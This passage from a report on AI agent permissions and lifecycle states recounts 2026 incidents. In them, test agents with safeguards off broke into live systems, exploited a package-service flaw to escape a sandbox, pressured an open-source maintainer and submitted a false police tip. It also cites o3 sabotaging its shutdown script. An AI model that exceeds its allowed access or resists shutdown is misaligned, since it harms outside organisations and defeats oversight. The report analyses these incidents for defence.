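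This is a better argument for human review at transitions than the plan-rejection figure. People may be no more alert to danger when they make a large decision, but they can supply limits that a reviewing model could not guess, and software can apply those limits to every later action. When the office manager gives the bookkeeping assistant access to the bank and mailbox, the entry condition could require the manager to state that the assistant may pay only suppliers on file and send the auditor only totals. The bank can enforce the supplier rule, and a reviewing model can check outgoing files against the rule about totals.

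The agent will sometimes need more access than the manager expected. Parkinson and colleagues warn that narrow permissions can lead people to approve broad increases in access to keep work moving, and suggest combining repeated needs into one request to the agent's owner. That request would be a new transition, and the manager could consider it while no task is waiting for the answer.

Some actions still warrant a prompt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging and later checks for low-risk navigation, but a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. For example, if the building firm's manager has to release each payment, the request could show the invoice, the matching order and the account number together.

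## When test agents reached live systems

An agent is executing when its tool calls take effect, whether in a test environment or on a live system. Developers often test agents by letting them run real commands in a purpose-built environment with fictional companies and records. In 2026, several agents that AI companies and a government institute were testing or using internally acted on other people's systems.

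In *test execution*, an agent's tool calls can affect only what the testers have set up. In *live execution*, they can affect something that other people own or rely on. If *R* is the set of systems the agent can reach and *T* is the set built for the test, the run is a test only if:

*R* ⊆ *T*

A single outside system in *R* makes the run live, even if the agent never touches it and nobody knows that the connection exists.

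### Why testers turn safeguards off

Most of the cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. In a common format called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Publicly released models usually come with classifiers that block such work, so testers switch the classifiers off to find out what the model itself can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

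| | Network closed | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | Offline work with little at stake | Normal use of a product |
| **Safeguards off** | A contained test | Only the model's own training stands between it and strangers' systems |

Agents at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute all ended up with safeguards off and the network open, but this happened in different ways.

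### Claude: a network left open by mistake

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test, which prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations in total. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

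An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company knew. Claude ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the released product, though it kept its safety training.

| Model | How it treated signs that the target was real | What it did |
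|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing the internet as simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Investigated, and at first concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
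| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the replays.

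Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. It found the earliest of the first three, which dated from April, after about three months, and the January incident after about seven. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic's new default for cyber evaluations is a sandbox without internet access, and testers should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is offline. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) extends the policy to outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It also describes a new classifier for Anthropic's own tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

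### OpenAI: a closed network with one exception

OpenAI had closed its test network, except that agents could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal service that could connect to the internet to fetch them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, looking for the answers to their test, had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get online and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

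The models ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but hadn't applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Some of these agents wrote that they were attacking a real outside company, Hugging Face, perhaps without authorisation, and carried on. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

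OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of it, and took it offline |
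| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents got online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents |

OpenAI took eleven days to detect the second escape, and its staff had seen warning signs nearly eight weeks before that alert. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had already found and contained the intruder.

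Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. This fits the Claude cases well. At OpenAI, though, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the people who responded let the run continue, so monitoring also needs a rule about what happens after an alert.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also restricted access to the research model, began requiring stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, and prohibited direct or indirect internet access for that work.

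### The AI Security Institute: a network opened on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In the test described in its *Incident Report*, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately gave agents open internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have.

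AISI ran one kind of challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

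AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes went beyond those limits even when they had correct instructions. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. This was much faster than at Anthropic or OpenAI, but for three days nobody was watching what the agents did.

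The activity began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the combination of open access and disabled classifiers. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

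Meta disclosed a related case in August. A testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

### Ordinary web tasks

Two further cases didn't involve a hacking exercise. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model was looking into the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it got into a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anyone can download some of the portal's data without logging in, but the government says the model also reached non-public areas.

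Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the Australian government's. OpenAI said its model accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the access a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had seen personal records.

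OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Albanese made the incident public two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays within the government as well.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there, suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

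The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude had presented itself as a possible witness, and investigators could have spent time on the tip or raised a family's hopes.

On 9 October, Anthropic published an account that included other unintended actions on real websites. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that, in one case, Claude submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

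### Would a label have helped?

Labeling these runs "test" would have achieved little, because the people running them already considered them tests. In the Claude incidents, the prompt contained a false "test" label, which Anthropic thinks may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

The false label also led new monitors to miss the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic ran them over the old transcripts, they treated the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. A monitor that relies on the agent's description of its surroundings can repeat the agent's mistake.

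Accurate information helps some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going in replays that made it more obvious that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers can't count on the evidence being that clear, so the boundary around a test shouldn't depend on what the model concludes.

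Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This is sensible because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. However, an agent may not follow it, as happened when Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted emails.

### Testing an enforced rule

A stronger alternative is a rule that software enforces:

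safeguards off ⇒ network closed

Before starting a run without safeguards, the software would try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If it connected, the run would not start. The software would repeat the check during the run.

| Case | Network as planned | What happened to it | Would the rule have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, four incidents | Closed | A mistake left it open | Yes, if software tested the connection itself |
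| Meta | Closed | A mistake left it open | Probably, on the same condition |
| AISI | Open | It stayed open | Yes, by forbidding the test as designed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed except for packages | Agents opened it through a flaw | Only with a strict definition of "closed" |
| Medicare portal | Open, judging by the task | Unclear | Probably not |
| Philadelphia police | Open | It stayed open | Probably not |

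The Claude incidents are the best evidence for the rule. Anthropic believes none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But putting the question "Is the network closed?" on a form would not have helped, because both companies would have answered yes in good faith.

OpenAI's case is harder because its agents had no direct internet access when they started. On 9 July, one agent tried to connect directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which was the boundary's exception for packages.

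A strict definition would therefore count indirect connections too. A network is closed only if there is no path of this kind, however many services it passes through:

sandbox → service → … → internet

OpenAI's environment would have failed this check before anyone knew about the flaw, because Artifactory could connect to the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara has the same structure, since it covers what someone could eventually reach as well as what they can reach now. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into the environment in advance, although an agent might then lack a package nobody had anticipated.

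OpenAI's new ban on indirect access comes close to this definition, but it still lets high-risk work use a cached web service for specific purposes. In May, agents used an earlier web cache to create files on Hugging Face, so the exception is safe only if the cache serves stored pages and can't send anything out.

Even a strict rule can't guarantee that the sandbox has no flaws. A check at the start also becomes less useful as the run continues, and the Claude runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the network opens partway through, the run should end automatically so that no one has to make the decision that OpenAI's staff got wrong on 27 June.

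The AISI case shows a drawback of the rule. Some evaluators want to know what a model can do with the whole internet available, and they can't learn this on a closed network. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions when testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its declared limits. This seems reasonable, because a monitor that can do this would block attacks on outsiders without blocking the attack that the test is meant to measure. An open network would then require at least one working safeguard outside the model, and the network should stay closed until testers have shown that the monitor works.

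The rule offers little protection in ordinary web tasks. Sending a false tip required no hacking, so there is no obvious reason a cyber classifier would have stopped it. Anthropic could have let Claude practise on copies of websites, or let it read live pages but not submit anything. Either would have protected the Philadelphia police from the false tip. Blocking submissions wouldn't have kept OpenAI's model from reading non-public files. Preventing that would have required limiting which parts of the portal it could open.

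Testers should also check that a task can be solved within its limits, because an agent that can't succeed legitimately, and can't give up, has more reason to look for a solution outside them. Before the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

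### Where each incident happened

The table below lists each incident under the transition where something went wrong. It adds a transition from test to live, which happens within the executing state. It leaves out flaws that researchers reported without evidence that anyone had exploited them.

These are publicised cases, so counting the rows can't show which transition fails most often. AI companies searched their own transcripts in 2026 and published what they found, but a small firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier has little reason to announce it. Even the cases with known totals are hard to compare, because the models, tasks and network access all differed. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (about 8%). Neither figure estimates the risk in everyday use.

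| Incident | Transition | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 and OpenClaw, February 2026 | Absent → installed | An intruder added an install script |
| Claude Desktop browser bridge, found April 2026 | Installed → partly enabled | The app registered with browsers without asking |
| ChatGPT's Mac app, July 2026 (disputed) | Installed → enabled | An update apparently let a chat app run commands |
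| Nx, August 2025 | Installed → executing | Malware started idle agents |
| Replit, July 2025 | Enabled → credentialed | Replit used one database for testing and live data |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Enabled → credentialed | Customers approved broad tokens, which thieves later used |
| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 (cause disputed) | Enabled → credentialed | The agent worked with an engineer's overly broad role |
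| Muse and Mac messages, September 2026 (disputed) | Enabled → credentialed | Meta and a columnist disagreed about consent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Executing → more credentials | The agent found a token in an unrelated file |
| Cline's bug-sorting agent, early 2026 | Credentialed → executing | Any GitHub user could start it |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Credentialed → executing | The agent acted despite an instruction to wait |
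| Muse and the keyboard sale, September 2026 | Credentialed → executing | One "always allow" covered the whole sale |
| Claude and four sets of outside systems, found July and August 2026 | Test → live | A mistake left the network open |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal use → live | A research model went beyond the public data |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test → live | Agents exploited a flaw in a permitted service |
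| AISI's cyber test, July 2026 | Test → live | Testers opened the network on purpose |
| Claude and the Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Test → live | The task used random pages on the live web |
| Claude and the government forms, reported October 2026 | Test or internal use → live | Claude submitted forms when it should have stopped |
| Meta's cyber test, disclosed August 2026 | Test → live | A mistake gave the model internet access |

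## Moving back down: suspension, expiry and removal

Designers of agent products usually plan how an agent will gain authority in more detail than how it will lose it. An agent can move back down in four ways, and each leaves something behind.

| Move | What stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The current task | The credentials, and any trigger that can start another run |
| Withdraw credentials | Access to outside services | The software, its schedule and any data it has already copied |
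| Disable | New runs | A task already under way, and any credential that still works |
| Uninstall | The program on that machine | Keys that outside services still accept, settings files and background services |

### Why the order matters

The table reverses the ladder, but following that order strictly can let an agent start running again after it is paused. If the office manager pauses the bookkeeping assistant during a task, the next invoice to reach the shared folder starts a new run, and the bank key still works. Disabling the assistant first prevents this, but in some products, disabling only stops the agent from getting new tokens.

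Microsoft Entra treats applications this way. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* explains that Entra refuses new tokens immediately, while existing ones stay valid until they expire. That is usually within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026). Suppose the building firm has registered its assistant in Entra:

- **10:00** The assistant receives a one-hour token for the firm's mailbox.
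- **10:10** A forged email tricks it into forwarding invoices to a stranger.
- **10:15** The manager deactivates the assistant.
- **11:00** The token expires.

If the service issues a token at time *i* with lifetime *L*, and someone disables the agent at time *d*, the token keeps working for:

max(0, *i* + *L* − *d*) = 10:00 + 60 minutes − 10:15 = 45 minutes

During those 45 minutes the assistant is installed, credentialed and executing but not enabled (1011), a combination that the strict ladder rules out. It can keep forwarding invoices unless someone also stops the task. Stopping the task wouldn't block a thief who had copied the token, so the manager would also need to cut off access at the mailbox. With five-minute tokens, the delay would be at most five minutes.

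Deactivation is also easy to undo. Entra keeps the application's permissions, and its owners can reactivate it unless the administrator removes them as owners first.

The data-analysis company Elastic enforces a safer order for programs that connect to its agent tools. According to its *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, an administrator can delete a program only after someone has revoked it, so nobody can remove the record while the access still works. Revoking a program ends all its connections, and its tokens fail the next time the service checks them. Restoring access means creating a new client and distributing new credentials, so Entra's reversible switch is better when an administrator only suspects a problem, provided someone deals with the remaining tokens.

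*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Asked how their organisations cut off an agent, 49% said they disable its identity, 49% revoke its session tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, while 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Respondents could choose several answers, so the figures don't show how many organisations both disable the identity and revoke the tokens. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke access quickly. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

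Baron also found that 43% of organisations run agents under shared accounts and 31% under a person's own identity. Disabling either kind of account can lock out a colleague or break another program, so administrators have a reason to hesitate. Giving each agent its own identity avoids this. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how to disable a single agent or block every agent in the organisation from getting tokens. It warns that a broad block might push teams to run agents under ordinary application identities, where they are harder to spot.

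Someone also has to check that a withdrawal worked. When Cline tried to replace its exposed publishing token, it checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The company now tests whether the old credential still works.

### Automatic demotion

People forget to withdraw authority, so some systems reduce it automatically. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Pausing after every block would be disruptive, since Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include at least one block.

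Isolated mistakes by the classifier should rarely trigger the lower limit. In Anthropic's test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If such mistakes were independent, the chance of it blocking three particular actions in a row would be:

0.004³ = 0.000000064, or about 1 in 16 million

Three blocks in a row probably have a common cause. Anthropic's guide to permission modes says the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. An agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal could also trigger the limit.

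This demotion is easy to reverse, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. If users resemble the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they are much worse than the classifier at recognising a dangerous command. In an unattended run, Claude keeps working no matter how many blocks accumulate. When administrators turn auto mode off for an organisation, sessions already running now leave it too, instead of staying in it until they end as they did before.

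According to Google's *App hibernation*, Android puts an app into hibernation after a few months without use. It resets the app's permissions and, since version 12, also stops its background work. Opening the app ends hibernation, but the user has to grant the permissions again. The Android Open Source Project describes a notification that lets the user reopen or delete hibernating apps. Google told The Register (2021) that it deliberately kept "a few months" vague so nobody could game the limit.

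The same rule would work less well for agents. Android can count an app as used when another program calls part of it, so an agent that writes a nightly report would seem active even if nobody had read one in months. Android also exempts apps without a launcher icon, which could include many background agents. It would make more sense to measure an agent's idle time from when a person last used its work or renewed its permissions.

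A credential with an expiry date lapses even if nobody notices it is unused, but automatic renewal can prevent this. In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through an AI tool from Context.ai. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that a Vercel employee had connected the tool to a Google work account and granted every permission it requested. Tools connected this way store refresh tokens on their own servers, so they can keep getting new access without asking the user. The tool is now deprecated, but retiring a product doesn't by itself cancel the tokens its users granted.

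### Runtime assurance contracts

An agent's permission can also become unsafe during a task because the facts behind it have changed. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a *runtime assurance contract*, a set of rules for how an agent's authority changes with the evidence. The contract contains mandatory checks, called gates, each of which returns pass, fail or unknown. The agent may act only if:

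the policy selects "act" **and** every applicable gate returns "pass"

In Zabolotnii's example, an agent is preparing a medication order. It has permission to use the ordering tool, but the patient's medication list is out of date, so the contract blocks the order. The agent has to refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval. If no qualified clinician can answer in time, the contract holds the task in a safe state or stops it. An approval lapses if the data, rules or action that the clinician reviewed change before the agent acts.

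A risk score, by contrast, lets good evidence outweigh bad. Zabolotnii uses a software vendor's example that gives three warning signs weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6. No single warning stops the action, and the two lighter ones together (0.55) don't either. If each warning is either present or absent, the score matches the gates in every case only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to stop the action.

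The evidence for the contract is limited. The contract gave the intended result in all 18 scripted scenarios, while a version that accepted old approvals after circumstances had changed did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the scenarios and the intended results, so these results mainly show that the rules are consistent. In a later test with 24 synthetic episodes, a separately built system with the same information performed just as well.

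Gates also can't stop faults that their detectors miss. An AI model that hadn't seen the software behind the gates wrote 79 changes that the gates should have stopped, but they let 35 through. Nineteen of those were test artefacts, dummy credentials or faults the detectors weren't meant to catch, so 16 were real misses. The most useful idea for readiness states is to treat "unknown" as a refusal, so that an agent can't act when one of its entry conditions can no longer be confirmed.

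### What stays behind

OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) gives the command `npm uninstall -g openclaw` for removing the copies of OpenClaw that Cline 2.3.0 left behind. That should be enough for a copy that nobody has set up.

This command isn't enough to remove a copy in use. OX Security's *You Can’t Just “Delete” OpenClaw* reports that it can leave a folder of keys and settings on the machine. It also removes OpenClaw's own cleanup command, which makes the folder harder to delete. In the same tests, keys stayed on the disk after the researchers deleted them in OpenClaw's web interface. OX Security sells security products, but OpenClaw's *Uninstall* supports removing the program last. Its steps are to stop the background service, unregister it, delete the stored data and then remove the program. It also includes instructions for a service that is still running after the program is gone.

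Uninstalling an agent does not cancel its access at other companies. The user still has to end sessions and replace keys at every service they connected, which is easier if they listed those services beforehand.

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* describes the same problem in organisations, where agents keep running with active permissions long after they have been replaced. It recommends five lifecycle stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. Each agent should have a named owner and a registry entry, and the organisation should review all its agents every quarter. When an agent is retired, an automated procedure should revoke its permissions, remove its resources and notify the systems that depend on it.

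The deprecated stage has a weakness. AWS defines a deprecated agent as one that is scheduled for removal and closed to new integrations, but doesn't say that it should lose any existing permissions. An agent could therefore stay deprecated for months with every permission it had in production.

AWS gives no figures for how common this is. Only 21% of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed for the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) had a formal process for retiring agents. According to the same survey, 82% of enterprises have agents they don't know about, and they can't retire those agents until they find them. Neither figure measures how many retired agents still have working credentials. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey.

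Researchers have also given the subject relatively little attention. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents' memory and other lasting state, including permissions and credentials. Only 72 (17%) dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. Authority was the rarest of the six properties they looked for, even though they searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and recovery. They call their counts scoping estimates, not a census.

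### The cost of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent can do damage if it happens at the wrong moment. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant can release payments itself, and works in this order:

1. Match the invoice to an order.
2. Draft the payment.
3. Release the payment.
4. Mark the invoice as paid.

If the manager withdraws the agent's access between steps 3 and 4, the money has been sent but the invoice is still recorded as unpaid. The agent on its next run, or a colleague working by hand, may pay it again. Finishing the task would have been harmless. Zabolotnii similarly notes that contracts that stop whenever evidence is missing can delay medical care or cause downtime. The tests didn't measure these harms, and none of the 24 episodes involved holding a task in a safe state.

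Let *q* be the chance that the remaining steps will cause harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of repairing a half-finished task. Stopping immediately is better on average if:

*q* × *H* > *C*

If a wrong payment would cost the firm $20,000 and sorting out the books would cost $300, the manager should stop the assistant whenever the chance of harm, *q*, is above 1.5%. Nobody can estimate *q* that precisely during an incident, but a designer can reduce the cost of sorting out the books, *C*, in advance. If that cost were only $30, the threshold would fall to 0.15%, and the manager could act on a much weaker suspicion.

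An agent can be stopped safely when the systems it has changed have consistent records. In the payment task, that means before step 3 or after step 4. Within a single database, software can group changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. A bank and an accounting program usually can't share a transaction, but the assistant could give each payment a unique reference, and the bank could reject any payment that reuses one. Stopping between steps 3 and 4 would then leave an error in the books without risking a second payment through the same route.

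The record of completed steps should be stored where the agent can't lose or alter it, and a person needs enough access to finish or undo the work. The manager should arrange that access before withdrawing the assistant's credentials, or there may be nobody who can correct the books. Research on this kind of recovery is also lacking. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works included a way to roll back decisions affected by bad stored information, and none measured how well recovery worked or what resources it required.

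A product could offer two controls, one that stops the agent at the next safe point and one that stops it immediately. Both should work from outside the agent and from wherever its owner is likely to be. Yue, for example, couldn't stop the OpenClaw agent from a phone. Restarting is an upward transition, so the assistant should recheck its approvals and the state of the accounts before it continues, since someone may have already paid the invoice by hand.

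## The case for fixed states, and the objections

The case for making installed, enabled, credentialed and executing explicit states rests on four premises:

1. The harm an agent can do differs between the states.
2. People can observe the transitions, and software can enforce them.
3. Most deployments keep the defaults they start with.
4. A few named states are easier to govern than thousands of separate permissions.

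If these four claims are true, a product can attach a default safeguard and an entry condition to each state to protect people who will never study its permissions. All four are partly true. The claim about harm needs the most revision, because it fails if the states must follow a single order.

### Does harm rise with each state?

The bookkeeping assistant became more dangerous each day of its first week, but it happened to meet the four conditions in order, which not all agents do. An assistant that is adding up an invoice and has no keys (1101) can produce a wrong total, while an idle assistant with the bank key (1110) can cost the firm its whole balance if a thief copies the key. Naming each agent by its highest condition would label the first "executing" and the second only "credentialed", so the strictest safeguards would go to the less dangerous agent.

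The definitions do settle the order of most combinations. Suppose that turning on one more condition never makes an agent safer. Then, if every condition that holds in combination *x* also holds in *y*:

harm(*x*) ≤ harm(*y*)

Eight combinations are ordinary: the five on the ladder, plus 0010, 1010 and 1101. They form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and this rule orders 22 of them. It can't order these six:

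- 0010 (a deleted agent's key still works) against 1000, 1100 or 1101
- 1010 (switched off, with the key left in its settings) against 1100 or 1101
- 1110 (idle with a key) against 1101

Each of these pairs compares an agent that has a credential with one that doesn't. Which is worse depends on what the credential gives access to, and no ranking of the four states can show that.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agents on two dimensions instead of a single scale. *Action-space* is the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do, and *autonomy* is the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal. Two of the framework's example agents differ on both dimensions, and neither is plainly riskier than the other. One can search and read any file by itself but can't change anything. The other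 can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

Zabolotnii also argues that authority isn't a single quantity to turn up or down, citing a study in which leading models tried to work out what access a task needed. The models left out permissions that the task required and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making them more cautious across the board would lead them to grant fewer unused or sensitive permissions but leave out more required ones.

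A description of one agent can also miss its authority over other agents. Parisel gives the example of an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it.

These are good objections to putting the states in a fixed order, but the argument for separate states requires only that the conditions each add their own kind of harm, in whatever order they arise. A tampered download is a risk once the agent is installed, an outsider can start the agent once it is enabled, a thief can use its key once it is credentialed, and the agent can misread an invoice once it is executing.

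The four states don't indicate how much harm an agent could do. An agent is "credentialed" whether its token can read one table or control a whole hosting account. IMDA's risk factors include whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change data as well as read it, and whether those changes are reversible. A useful record would need these details alongside the state.

### Can anyone see and control the transitions?

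Operating systems show that software can control some of these transitions. Android keeps an unopened app from starting itself, and systemd can make a service's password available only while the service is running.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes activity. In this report's terms, that is a condition for returning to the executing state after an incident. The recommendation is one of ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.)

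On an ordinary laptop, though, an agent can become credentialed without a step that a person could approve. A coding agent inherits its user's login when it starts. Cursor found the Railway token in a file. A rule requiring approval before anyone grants credentials does nothing in either case, because nobody grants them. The remedy is to limit what the agent can reach by running it in a sandbox without the user's keys, and to record each key's use at the service that accepts it.

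The software that enforces a transition also has to be beyond the agent's control. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 could edit its shutdown script and sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs.

State labels are also uninformative for always-on agents, because the labels rarely change. Someone setting up OpenClaw may install it, sign in to several accounts and start it within a few minutes. It then stays installed, enabled, credentialed and ready to act for months.

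But an agent can run all the time without holding every key all the time. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant handles 20 invoices a day and needs the bank for two minutes each time. If a separate program issues a key for each invoice and cancels it two minutes later, the assistant has access to the bank for 40 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 2.8%. This takes 20 upward and 20 downward transitions a day. The manager can't approve them all, so software would have to make them within limits the manager set in advance. Access time falls less for an agent that watches a mailbox, because it needs some access just to notice a new message. Another program could watch the mailbox instead and start the agent when a message arrives.

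A downward transition can also become unusable in practice even though the control for it still works. Mallah distinguishes having the authority to shut an agent down from being able to manage without it. After two years with the assistant, the building firm may have nobody who remembers how to match invoices to orders. The manager could still switch the assistant off, but might hesitate for days while suppliers waited to be paid. Paying suppliers by hand for an occasional week would keep shutdown a usable option.

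### Do defaults decide what most people get?

The Firefox figures show that few people use an off switch, but not how many wanted to. If the same is true of agents, most users' protection depends on the default settings, and so on the vendor choosing them well. IMDA describes OpenClaw's settings as permissive by default and advises organisations to tighten them, for example by restricting who can message the agent and giving it its own identity and credentials. Anyone who installs OpenClaw without reading that advice gets the permissive settings.

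The most important default may be what happens when nobody acts. Mallah proposes that permissions expire unless someone renews them. The proposal is modeled on nuclear and chemical plants, where a safe design falls back to a constrained state without anyone's help.

People turn off strict defaults that keep them from getting their work done. Some Codex users responded to frequent questions by switching to full access, and Mac users often grant Full Disk Access to fix a problem with one folder. A person who overrides a strict default may end up with less protection than a moderate one would have given.

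Let *s* be the share of users who keep the strict default. Let *h*ₛ be the expected harm for those users, *h*ₒ the harm for users who turn the protection off, and *h*ₘ the harm under a moderate default that everybody keeps. The strict default is better if:

*s* × *h*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *h*ₒ < *h*ₘ

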